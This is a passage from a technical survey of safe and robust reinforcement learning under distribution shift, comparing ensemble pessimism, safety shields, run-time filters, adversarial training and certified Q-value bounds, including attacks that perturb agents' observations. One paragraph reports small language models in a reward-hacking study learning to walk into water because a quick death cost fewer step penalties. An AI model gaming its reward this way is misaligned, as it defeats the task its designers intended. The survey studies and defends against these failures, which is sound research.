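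Before the shift happens, someone also has to set the threshold at which the agent asks for help. Danesh and colleagues did this by rehearsing with a half-trained copy of the agent, which could call on the finished agent as its expert. In most environments, this produced a rule nearly as good as one chosen under the real test conditions, but CoinRun was one of two clear exceptions.

Ensemble disagreement can become uninformative far from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) examined five networks that predict the movements of a simulated running robot. When the robot behaved much as it had in the training data, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their errors was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect ordering. When it acted at random, the correlation was 0.03. The failure isn't universal, since two other families of model scored 0.78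 and 0.42 in a related test that included unfamiliar behaviour.

A signal can also detect that conditions have changed without showing which steps are dangerous. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, trained an agent to cross eight-by-eight grids with holes in them, then moved it to smaller grids. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the agent's network 100 times and comparing the outputs. When uncertainty exceeded a threshold, a language model could override the agent's move. On four-by-four grids, the agent alone never reached the goal, while with either of the two largest language models it averaged a reward of 0.95 out of 1. However, uncertainty exceeded the threshold at every step on the smaller grids. On grids of the familiar size, the agent consulted the largest model on 24% to 58% of steps, with no real improvement. Results also depended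 on the language model, since with medium-sized ones the agent earned almost no reward on the smaller grids.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a robot to decide when to ask, instead of setting a threshold on uncertainty. Asking too often overloads the supervisor, and asking late can make a failure unrecoverable, so the robot learns from a log of past interventions which requests were helpful. Its caution then comes from training again, and depends on the log containing similar problems.

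### A bridge moved by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) set a stricter lava test two years before the study with nine networks. The agent trains on a single map, where a bridge crosses a lava lake, and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues ruled out training on many versions of the map because the shifted map would then be another example of what the agent had practised.

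Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. Two standard agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted maps, sometimes running straight at the lava and sometimes bumping into the same wall for the whole episode. Leike and colleagues suggest that a policy could either sense the lava and steer around it or take the path that stays furthest from where the lava was in training. The second approach would give some protection even against changes that the agent cannot observe in time.

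*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) tests looking further ahead as a remedy for delayed danger. It does this on shifted grids with a shield, a run-time filter that replaces unsafe actions. The agent learns Q-values on one map, then meets either new obstacles across its usual path or a gate that stays shut until the third step. An ordinary shield replaces an unsafe move with a stop. The look-ahead shield checks whether the agent's planned moves stay safe for N further steps. If they don't, it makes a temporary copy of the nearby Q-values, updates the copy by simulating moves with the shield active, and uses the updated copy to pick the next move, leaving the original values unchanged.

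The table gives the number of steps each agent took, divided by the number on the best safe path.

| | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | collides | collides |
| Shield that only stops | stuck | 1.00 |
| Look-ahead shield, N = 0 | stuck | 1.07 |
| Look-ahead shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Look-ahead shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Agent retrained on the new map | 1.00 | 1.35 |

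On the map with new obstacles, the agent stayed safe but got stuck without look-ahead, and it reached the goal with one step of look-ahead. A second step improved the path only slightly and raised the computing time per move from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. The shield that only stops the agent did best at the gate only because the gate soon opened.

The experiment also compares the shield with a retrained agent, but that agent practised on the new map, so the comparison tests adaptation after a shift rather than robust training before it. The shield also had an advantage that the agents in the lava test lacked, because Jin and colleagues assume that someone supplies a safe fallback and a correct safety check for the new conditions. The shield therefore already accounted for obstacles that were new to the agent's Q-values. Moving obstacles would be harder to handle, because an obstacle that moves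 one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half of these grids, so a shield that guards against every possible position would leave the agent little room to move.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the lava task to language models as a map made of text characters. Four models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, had average scores between −54.7 and −6.5, against a maximum of about 40. The task is called "Distributional Shift", but the researchers had not trained these models on the original map, so the scores reflect how well the models read an unfamiliar map more than how well they coped with a change. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini moved up towards the lava because it wrongly concluded that it was in line with the gap.

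The researchers then trained smaller models on the task by reinforcement learning, and validation scores rose along with training scores. This is evidence of robustness to new maps only if the training excluded the validation maps. None of these agents used an ensemble or a lower bound, so the study tests training alone. Training could also make an agent less careful. In another gridworld, the agent has to reach a goal without touching water, but most of the smaller models learned to walk into the water. They had mistaken it for the goal, and the mistake persisted because a quick death incurred fewer step penalties than a long, unsuccessful search.

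## Driving a wider car than any seen in training

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) compared pessimistic planning with adversarial training on the same tasks, which the studies of digits and lava did not do. Their motivating example is a driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who goes slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how it handles. Their method, CARL, first trains an agent in many simulated settings where crashes do no lasting harm, then moves it to a new setting where a crash ends the episode.

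In the main driving task, an agent has to steer a simulated car right at a corner. The agent loses points at each step in proportion to the car's distance from the goal and gets a bonus of 100 for arriving. The car's width changes between training episodes, but the agent never observes it. The table gives the shifts in this task and three others.

| Task | Practice settings | Furthest test | Catastrophe |
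|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a corner | car width 0.05 to 0.1 | width 0.20 | car touches the road's edge |
| Balance a pole on a cart | pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | length 2.5 | pole or cart falls |
| Run on two legs (the "half-cheetah") | one joint disabled at random | a joint that always worked in practice | head touches the floor |
| Rotate two balls in a robot hand | ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | size 0.029 | a ball drops |

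### Scoring a plan by its bad outcomes

CARL is model-based, meaning that it learns to predict how its environment responds and then plans with those predictions. It has an ensemble of five networks, or three for the robot hand. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state. To choose an action, the planner repeats four steps:

1. Propose several hundred sequences of actions, each 25 steps long in the driving task.
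2. Run each sequence through the networks many times to get a spread of possible futures.
3. Score each sequence, and search for better ones near those with the highest scores.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then plan again from the new state.

An ordinary planner of this kind scores a sequence by its average predicted reward. CARL changes only this scoring rule, in one of two ways.

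The reward version averages the worst half of the predicted futures, which is conditional value at risk at a level of one half. The futures differ partly because the networks make different predictions and partly because each network's predictions are probabilistic, so the worst half reflects both kinds of uncertainty.

The state version needs extra information. During practice, the simulator labels every state as safe or catastrophic, and the networks learn to predict the label. The score of a sequence A is then:

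score(A) = average predicted reward − λ × g(A)

g(A) is the share of networks that put the chance of catastrophe above 0.5 at each step, summed over all steps of the plan. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10,000 times the number of networks, so one network's warning at one step lowers a plan's score by 10,000 points, while completing the turn adds 100. In practice, a single network can rule out a plan as long as some other plan has no warnings. The penalty also covers the whole plan, so it can include a crash several steps away, which a blocking classifier that checks one move would miss.

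CARL keeps learning in the new setting by adding each new experience to its training data and continuing to train the networks. Its predictions should improve as driving cautiously gives it more time to learn.

### An opponent that applies forces

The main rival was RARL, introduced by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. It is model-free, meaning that the agent learns a policy directly from rewards without a model to plan with. RARL is based on the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot experiences a force against its direction of motion. An agent that can withstand any force within some limit should therefore cope with many simulator errors that nobody listed.

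RARL trains a second agent, the opponent, to apply those forces at chosen points, such as a running robot's feet. The opponent's reward is the negative of the first agent's. The objective is the max-min of robust training, where the minimum is over the opponent's policies.

In practice the agent and the opponent take turns training, each against a fixed version of the other. If the opponent never changed, the agent could learn to counter its particular behavior. The limit on the opponent's force sets how severe the worst case is, and too high a limit can prevent the agent from learning the task at all.

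Pinto and colleagues trained their agents with one body mass and one level of friction and tested them with others. On the two robots where the researchers varied both, the RARL agents scored higher than ordinary ones for most combinations. In familiar conditions, the best RARL policy scored higher than the best ordinary policy on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and slightly lower on a one-legged hopper (3,590 against 3,614). However, *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the opponent can learn faster than the agent, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable.

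In the comparison with CARL, the opponent pushed on the pole and on the half-cheetah's torso and feet, and it disturbed the car's motors. Disturbing the motors can push a car off course, but it doesn't bring the edge of the road closer the way a wider body does, so the opponent's uncertainty set was a poor fit for the driving task.

### How the methods did further from practice

On familiar pole lengths and car widths, CARL's state version did slightly worse than the best alternatives. It gained an advantage as the tests moved further from the training conditions. With the widest car, it was the only method that completed the turn, while the others hit the road's edge in nearly every episode. With the longest pole, every method failed almost every time, but both versions of CARL kept the pole up longer than the other methods did.

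RARL did poorly on the pole and car tasks when given twice as many practice episodes as CARL. With 20 times as many, it was competitive on both tasks but still fell behind in the tests furthest from the training conditions. On the half-cheetah, CARL's state version reached a reward of about 1,400, against about 1,200 for RARL with 20 times the practice. RARL also had a catastrophe in every half-cheetah episode, while CARL's state version had the fewest catastrophes of any method.

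The reward version was much less reliable, reaching only about 750 on the half-cheetah. RARL could not learn to control the robot hand. On that task, the reward version dropped the balls more often than an ordinary planner at every size, while the state version dropped them less often at every size and earned more reward at five of the six.

Each of these rewards is the best from any episode so far, averaged over ten runs. A method that crashes nine times and succeeds once can score well on that measure, so the catastrophe counts are at least as important. Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold at which a network raised a warning. When they lowered it from 0.5 to 0.25, the car often didn't turn at all, and sometimes hit a different edge of the road instead. A threshold of 0.75 gave the best results at familiar widths and pole lengths, but the most collisions when the car was wide.

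### What the comparison can show

CARL and RARL differ in much more than where their caution comes from. One difference is that CARL plans with a learned model. The ordinary planner, which had the same kind of networks as CARL but no pessimism, also reached about 1,200 on the half-cheetah with a twentieth of RARL's practice. Planning with a model is therefore the main reason CARL needed less practice than RARL.

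The comparison is also complicated because the agents kept learning during the test, which lasted ten episodes in three of the tasks. In the half-cheetah task, the state version started with rewards similar to those of the ordinary planner and the heavily trained RARL agent, and pulled ahead only about halfway through. Its caution helped it adapt there, but didn't raise its rewards at the start. With the wide car, the long pole and the large balls, it was ahead from the first episode.

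The ordinary planner is a cleaner comparison than RARL for isolating the effect of pessimism. It trained in the same settings as the reward version and kept learning in the same way, differing only in how it scored plans. Pessimism about reward helped with the long pole but hurt on the half-cheetah and with the robot hand.

The consistent gains came from the state version, which had catastrophe labels that the ordinary planner and RARL lacked. Those labels may have mattered more than usual because, in every task but the hand, a catastrophe ended the episode during the test but not during practice. An agent that planned by reward alone could easily underestimate how bad a crash would be. The researchers didn't give the labels to a planner without the strong penalty, or to an agent trained against an opponent, so the labels could account for much of the advantage.

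Starting from the same moment with identical network weights, the ordinary planner clipped the corner, while the risk-averse state version drove more slowly and took a wider turn. In some episodes, the risk-averse version swung very wide, backed up, and then finished the turn. These are examples rather than statistics, but they show that changing only the scoring rule can change how the agent drives.

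CARL also depends on varied practice, as domain randomisation does. Because the car's width changed and the agent couldn't see it, the same position near the edge was safe in some episodes and a crash in others, which was a source of uncertainty in the networks' predictions. If every practice car had been 0.05 wide, the networks might all have predicted that the position was safe. CARL adds pessimism to varied training, so its results provide little evidence about how pessimism works without that variation.

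More recent evidence suggests that the advantage of robust training often shrinks under severe shifts, as RARL's did. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust training methods, including RARL, and 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance. On a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of shift and by 5.1 at the most severe. Methods didn't reliably do best on the kind of shift they were designed for. None of these tests compared robust training with pessimism added at deployment.

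A task in the same benchmark, in which a robot arm opens a drawer, gives another reason to think that a separate signal for danger matters. Two methods reached 99.6% on task performance. One, trained with randomised physics alone, exceeded the limits on joint movement in every episode. The other, also trained with a penalty for uncertain safety costs, stayed within them in 84% of episodes.

Adversarial training has also begun to use ensembles. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train a policy in an ensemble of simulated worlds and give more weight to the worlds where it currently does badly. They report better results than earlier robust methods in unfamiliar conditions.

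### Risk aversion in the training objective

*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) adds risk aversion during training and compares this with a simple change to the training data. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid, collecting items and delivering them to a fixed cell. It gains 15 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each move. In training, items are more likely to appear in some cells than in others. The tests change these probabilities in eleven ways.

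The standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, maximises the expected total reward R. The risk-sensitive version maximises a different quantity, which for small β is approximately:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) × Var[R]

E[R] is the expected reward and Var[R] is the variance of the reward. A negative β penalises variance, so the agent prefers steady returns. Changing β requires retraining, so this method does not add pessimism at deployment.

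The rival approach keeps the standard objective but moves some of the training items to random cells. The researchers also tried entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for varying its choices. They scored each agent by how far it beat a simple rule that goes for the most profitable item, with 100% set by an agent trained on the new pattern. If that agent beats the rule by 10 points and another beats it by 2, the second scores 20%.

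| | Average score under new patterns |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 20% |
| Risk-averse objective, best setting | 53% |
| Entropy regularisation, best setting | 60% |
| At least 40% of items moved at random | about 60% to 80% |

Altering the data gave the most robustness, but large alterations lowered performance on the original pattern. Entropy regularisation also lowered performance on that pattern, while risk aversion improved it except when β was so negative that training became unstable. Enders and colleagues calculate that the risk-averse agent beats the entropy-regularised one overall if the original pattern counts for at least 37% of the score.

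The test favoured training on altered data. Randomly placed items turn up in every cell, and all the new patterns were arrangements of items on the same grid, so the agent had already practised something close to each of them. Altering the data this way requires a simulator and some idea of what might change. The risk-averse objective requires neither, but like other risk-averse objectives, it guards against chance and not against lack of knowledge.

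### Run-time filters for robots

Newer work in robotics adds caution after training by using run-time filters like the shield on the shifted grids. When a filter predicts danger, a separate safety policy takes over.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a filter that treats high epistemic uncertainty as a danger in itself. It relies on a world model, which compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. When an ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter counts the predicted state as a failure, as it would if a block had toppled. The researchers set the threshold so that familiar situations would rarely exceed it, then trained the filter within the world model's predictions to avoid both kinds of failure. The filter leaves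 the robot's policy unchanged, but changing the threshold requires training a new filter.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
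| UNISafe, counting chance as well | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe's uncertainty, no failure examples | 71% | 28% | 1% |

When the filter mixed chance with lack of knowledge (fourth row), the robot stalled in more than a quarter of its attempts and failed only slightly less often. The filter in the last row, which learned only from successful attempts and treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous, prevented far fewer failures. As with CARL, uncertainty worked much better when combined with examples of what to avoid. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where it prevented more collapses than the filter without uncertainty. Their method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance appears while it works.

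Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested such a disturbance by simulating a car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed, so UNISafe did not intervene and the car hit an obstacle. All the networks had learned the old speed, so they shared the same error, just as the three networks in the snow example all overrated keeping speed.

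Camera-based models may be especially prone to this. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that these models' long-range predictions can drift back towards familiar situations, so disagreement falls while the error stays large. By contrast, in an ensemble that predicts a robot's physical state directly, as CARL does, unfamiliar starting points led to growing errors and high disagreement. Even useful disagreement can be far too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robot world model's predictions 100 steps ahead. Ranges that should have contained the true value about 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time, even though the networks were trained independently.

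Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the error directly, by comparing the world model's prediction at each step with what the cameras show. Recent errors set the radius of an uncertainty set around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest safety value in that set. This is deployment-time pessimism in the strict sense, since no network changes, but the size of the set depends on observed errors instead of disagreement. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

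On a simulated robot arm with mismatched timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. The error-based filter completed more tasks than any other method and had far fewer failures than the two filters that ignored disagreement. In a test on a real arm, the researchers replayed recordings of failed attempts to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, the error-based filter rescued twice as many attempts as the next-best filter. It can still react too late, because it can measure an error only after the error has happened. It therefore starts each run with the largest radius it allows.

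A filter can also be part of training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross a field of obstacles, using a filter that had the obstacles' positions. Some agents trained with the filter correcting their moves, some with a penalty for moves that the filter would have corrected, and some with both. The table gives their success rates in 1,000 new layouts.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
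|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

An agent trained with the filter but no penalty did worse when the filter was removed than an agent trained without one. The filter had always corrected its mistakes, so it had little incentive to learn to avoid obstacles, and adding the penalty gave it one. *SAFTER* (2026) reports a similar result for a navigation policy trained together with its filter. On the training maps, the policy succeeded 95.1% of the time with the filter off and 99.7% with it on.

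These filters use known geometry instead of epistemic uncertainty, and the obstacles were of a familiar kind, so neither result shows how an agent would cope with a danger the filter couldn't recognise. Yang and colleagues also didn't test an ordinary agent with the filter added only after training, the combination that would best separate the two approaches.

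## The same value bounds used at execution and in training

Research on faulty observations comes closer to separating the two approaches, because researchers have used the same kind of bound on Q-values both to choose actions and to train networks. In these studies the world behaves as it did in training, but the agent may misread it because a sensor is noisy or an attacker has altered an image, for instance to make another car look farther away than it is. The agent assumes that the true state lies within some distance ε of what it observes, and the states within that distance form the uncertainty set.

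The bounds used here come from a single network and cover every input within ε, unlike an ensemble's lower bound. They give the lowest and highest Q-value the network could output for each action if the true input were anywhere in that range.

### Passing an interval through a network

Calculating the exact range takes too long for an agent that has to act in real time, so researchers calculate a wider range that is certain to contain it. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest possible value of each input and works through the network layer by layer, with each layer computing weighted sums. The lowest possible sum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight, and the highest sum uses the opposite ends. The network then applies a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with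 zero, so a range of −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2. The ranges from the last layer are the bounds on the Q-values.

These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose the agent observes x = 1, ε is 0.5, and the network computes:

Q = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The first term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the calculation puts Q between 0 and 1.5, but the true range is only 0.5 to 1. The calculation treats the two terms as independent although both depend on the same x. For Q to reach 0, x would have to be 0.5 in the first term and 1.5 in the second. This kind of error can build up over many layers.

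Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, get tighter bounds by tracking how each term depends on the input. In the example above, their method gives a range of 0.5 to 1.25. The remaining error comes from ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative, and it grows with ε. In one of their tests with a large ε, the lowest value found by sampling inputs was 0.3, while the calculated lower bound was 0.16.

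### Three ways to use the bounds

Suppose a car observes another car ahead, and its network has these values for two actions:

| | Value at the observed position | Lowest within ε | Highest within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Slow down | 6 | 5 | 7 |

An ordinary agent keeps its speed because it estimates the value of doing so at 8, compared with 6 for slowing down. Everett and colleagues' method, CARRL, leaves the network unchanged but takes the action whose value has the highest lower bound. It slows down because the lower bound is 5 for slowing down and 2 for keeping speed.

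Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use the bounds in training instead. Their method, RADIAL, penalises overlap between the ranges, since an attacker may be able to exploit an overlap to change the agent's choice. If the agent took action a, the penalty for each other action y with a lower value is:

(Q(a) − Q(y)) × max(0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + margin)

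The margin is half the difference between the two Q-values. In the example, the penalty is 2 × (7 − 2 + 1) = 12. Multiplying by the difference keeps the penalty small for confusing two actions that are almost equally good. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary loss. If training narrowed the ranges to 7.5–8.5 for keeping speed and 5.8–6.2 for slowing down, the penalty would be zero. No misreading within ε could then change the agent's choice, and the car would keep its speed.

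The same bounds therefore lead CARRL to slow down and RADIAL to make the original choice more stable. RADIAL's approach is better if the low value of 2 came from a loose bound or an oversensitive network. But if the other car really is close enough to make keeping speed dangerous, slowing down is sensible. In RADIAL's training, only the ordinary loss, which fits the network to actual rewards, preserves that difference in value.

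Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduce a method called WocaR, which also considers later steps. It uses the bounds to find every action that an attacker might be able to make the agent choose. An action is on this list if its highest value exceeds the lowest value of every other action, so both actions in the example are. WocaR then trains an extra network to estimate worst-case values:

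worst-case value = reward + discount factor × the lowest worst-case value among the actions an attacker could cause next

If the worst-case values in the example were also 8 and 6, an earlier action that led to this situation would get credit for 6, not the 8 that ordinary Q-learning would use. WocaR trains the agent to choose actions with high ordinary and worst-case values. The agent can then learn to avoid places where a misreading would be dangerous. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe without an attack, but a small deviation on the route near the bomb is fatal.

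CARRL's bound covers an error in the current observation, but the Q-values in it are calculated as if all later observations will be correct. Liang and colleagues point out that an action that looks safe now can therefore lead to a state where the next attack does great damage.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RADIAL and WocaR as versions of one formula, an ordinary training loss plus λ times a robustness term. CARRL has no such term, and even RADIAL and WocaR, which both apply the bounds in training, use them for different purposes. All three methods use roughly the same type of bound, but they differ in objective as well as timing, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of timing.

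### How much caution CARRL adds

CARRL's main practical advantage is that users can change ε without retraining. Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a small network that balances a pole on a cart. Without an attack, the network kept the pole balanced for the maximum of 200 steps. An attack that shifted each reading by up to 0.075 cut this to 105 steps, and CARRL with ε at 0.1 brought it back to 200. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds.

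The agent performs worse when ε is too large. In another task, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting a second moving agent. Under attack, its reward rose until ε was about 0.1 and dropped significantly once ε exceeded about 0.2. With ε at 2.0, the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though its observations were accurate. Everett and colleagues suggest that very cautious moves took it to positions far from its training data, where its Q-values were unreliable. Pessimism about observations can thus cause a distribution shift.

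CARRL also provides a certificate, an upper limit on how much value the agent can lose by not knowing the true state. This limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one, or 10 − 5 = 5 in the two-car example. The certificate depends on the network's accuracy, because Everett and colleagues assume that training has produced correct Q-values. They note that if every value could be off by the same fixed amount, widening all the bounds to allow for this would not change which action CARRL picks. But a network that overrates speed on snow can produce a high lower bound for maintaining the car's speed.

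CARRL also helped under a shift it was not designed for. The agent had trained with other agents that either cooperated or went straight to their goals, and was then tested against one that tried to hit it. Its observations were correct, but raising ε still reduced collisions, because an agent that allows for errors in the other's position keeps farther away from it. The gain in reward was smaller than under false observations. This is some evidence that deployment-time pessimism can help with an unanticipated shift, although it worked here because the new danger also came from the other agent's position.

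### Scores lost and scores kept

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested CARRL, RADIAL and WocaR on the same tasks. Their learned attacker is a separate agent that they trained to minimise each defended agent's score. It shifts the reported position of a nearby car in the driving tasks and moves the whole image by several pixels in the Atari games. The gradient attack uses the defended network's weights to find small input changes that are likely to change its action. In the Atari games, it can alter each pixel's brightness by up to 5 levels out of 255.

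The table covers two games and a motorway driving task. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| | No attack | Learned attacker | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, CARRL | 849 | 830 | 790 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 1,349 | 997 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, WocaR | 1,220 | 1,207 | 1,154 |
| Pong, CARRL | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Pong, WocaR | 21 | 18.7 | 20 |
| Highway, CARRL | 24.4 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
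| Highway, RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| Highway, WocaR | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

On BankHeist, CARRL lost only 2% of its score to the learned attacker, while RADIAL lost 26%. RADIAL still finished with more points, because CARRL scored over a third below the possible score even without an attack. CARRL might suit someone who cares mainly about predictable performance, but RADIAL is the better of the two for score under attack, and WocaR did better than either. All three defences were worth having, since an ordinary network scored 1,325 without an attack and almost nothing under both attacks.

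None of the three defended agents did well on the motorway. Against the learned attacker, CARRL lost 80% of its score and RADIAL lost 92%. Under the gradient attack, an ordinary network averaged 15.7, more than any of the defended agents, although its results varied widely.

Belaire and colleagues ran eight such tasks, four in driving and four in games. Without an attack, CARRL scored below RADIAL on all eight. Under the learned attacker, CARRL scored higher on five, tied on one and scored lower on two. Under the gradient attack, RADIAL scored higher on seven. The gradient attack is close to what RADIAL trains against, while the learned attacker in the games moves the whole image, which can change individual pixels far more than RADIAL's training allows for. The results suggest that CARRL's caution worked better against a different kind of error, but CARRL scored much lower in familiar conditions.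 WocaR complicates this conclusion because, like RADIAL, it builds in robustness during training, yet it beat CARRL on six of the eight tasks under the learned attacker.

A smaller test on the motorway helps to explain RADIAL's large losses. Belaire and colleagues used an attack that strikes only at chosen moments, and counted how often it changed the agent's action. Only 5% of attempts against RADIAL succeeded, but its score fell from about 22 to 4.2. Against one of Belaire and colleagues' own agents, 60% of attempts succeeded, yet the score fell only to 20.1. An agent whose actions rarely change under attack can still drive so close to other cars that a single wrong action is disastrous.

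Their own method trains the agent to minimise total regret over time. Regret at each step is the reward for an action in the observed state minus the lowest reward the same action would earn in any state within ε. In driving, this favours leaving a wide gap, because the outcome then depends less on where the other cars are. An action that is equally bad in every nearby state has no regret, so one version of the method also weighs regret against ordinary value. The best version overall, RAD-PPO, scored at least 1,301 on BankHeist, 20.1 on Pong and 20.0 on the motorway under either attack.

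The researchers were testing their own method against its rivals, and the comparison has several weaknesses:

- RAD-PPO uses a different learning algorithm, PPO, from the three rivals in these tasks. On the motorway, an undefended PPO agent scored 13.6 under the learned attacker, against 3.7 for the undefended version of the rivals' algorithm. The regret method built on the rivals' algorithm did better than all three on BankHeist and the motorway under the gradient attack, but on Pong it scored 14 while RADIAL scored 21.
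- The attacks came only on every second step in driving and every fifth step in the games. Liang and colleagues used a stronger learned attacker on BankHeist, with a smaller limit on changes to each pixel, and it cut WocaR's score to 754.
- Rival methods tend to do worse than in their inventors' hands. On the half-cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, Belaire and colleagues give WocaR 3,993 points without an attack, while Liang and colleagues give it 6,032. Liang and colleagues in turn give RADIAL 1,178 on BankHeist, while Oikarinen and colleagues give it about 1,350.

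### Why the methods could work together

CARRL needs tight bounds to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, and ordinary training does nothing to produce them. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often the bounds could prove that changing each pixel by up to one brightness level would not alter the agent's action. In four Atari games, the bounds could prove this 0% of the time for ordinary networks and between 89% and 99.8% of the time after RADIAL training.

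Part of that gap is real fragility, since attacks of this size reduced the ordinary networks to very low scores. The rest seems to come from loose bounds. An ordinary agent trained with a different algorithm, A3C, kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under gradient attacks three times as large, but a worst-case estimate based on the bounds gave it −21 even for the smaller change. The attack may have missed a weakness, but the 42-point difference suggests that the bounds allowed for many errors the network would not make.

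Loose bounds matter less in small networks. Everett and colleagues found that, for ε below 0.1, a slower, tighter calculation led to the same action as CARRL more than 99% of the time. For Pong, where the agent's network is much larger, they avoided bounds and had the agent evaluate each possible position of the ball.

Training with RADIAL and then acting with CARRL could therefore combine their strengths. Where RADIAL has fully separated the ranges, the action with the best lower bound also has the best ordinary value, so CARRL would not reduce performance. It would change the agent's behaviour only where the ranges still overlap, or where its users had set a larger ε than in training. Belaire and colleagues tested the methods separately, so their results don't show how well the combination would work.

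### Errors larger or stranger than ε

All of these methods require choosing ε in advance. This is easiest for an ordinary sensor, because its data sheet usually lists the typical size of its errors. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors if they follow a bell curve. Choosing ε is harder for attacks, because the best ε in their experiments was close to the size of the attack, which the agent would not normally know.

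Robust training can tolerate some underestimation of how large the changes will be. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL agents for changes of one brightness level and tested them with changes of five. In Pong, the agent still scored a perfect 21, and in BankHeist its score fell only from about 1,350 to 1,183. But in RoadRunner, a chase game, it lost almost half its score.

RADIAL training did not help agents in new surroundings. In CoinRun, the game with the coin at the end of each level, Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on new ones. Without an attack, the RADIAL agent scored 6.66 on the new levels and the ordinary agent 6.65. When an attack changed pixels by up to five intensity levels, the RADIAL agent kept its score and the ordinary agent fell to 3.36. On the training levels without an attack, RADIAL training lowered the score from 8.31 to 7.12.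 Oikarinen and colleagues say that their method does not address changes in the environment. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) likewise argues that both RADIAL and WocaR would struggle against an attacker who alters the agent's actual starting situation.

Research on the bounds continues with *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which seeks guarantees for agents that also try to avoid bad outcomes due to chance.

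### Training against one attacker

RADIAL and WocaR don't have to run an attacker during training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) distinguishes such methods from attack-driven ones, which train the agent on observations that an attacker has altered, rather than pushing the robot as RARL's opponent did.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, built an attacker called PA-AD. One part learns which way to push the agent's choices, and the other finds a change to the observation that pushes them that way. Because PA-AD learns from the agent's long-run reward, it can steer the agent toward a bad outcome several steps away. Sun and colleagues also trained agents against PA-AD, which made the agents more robust to strong attacks.

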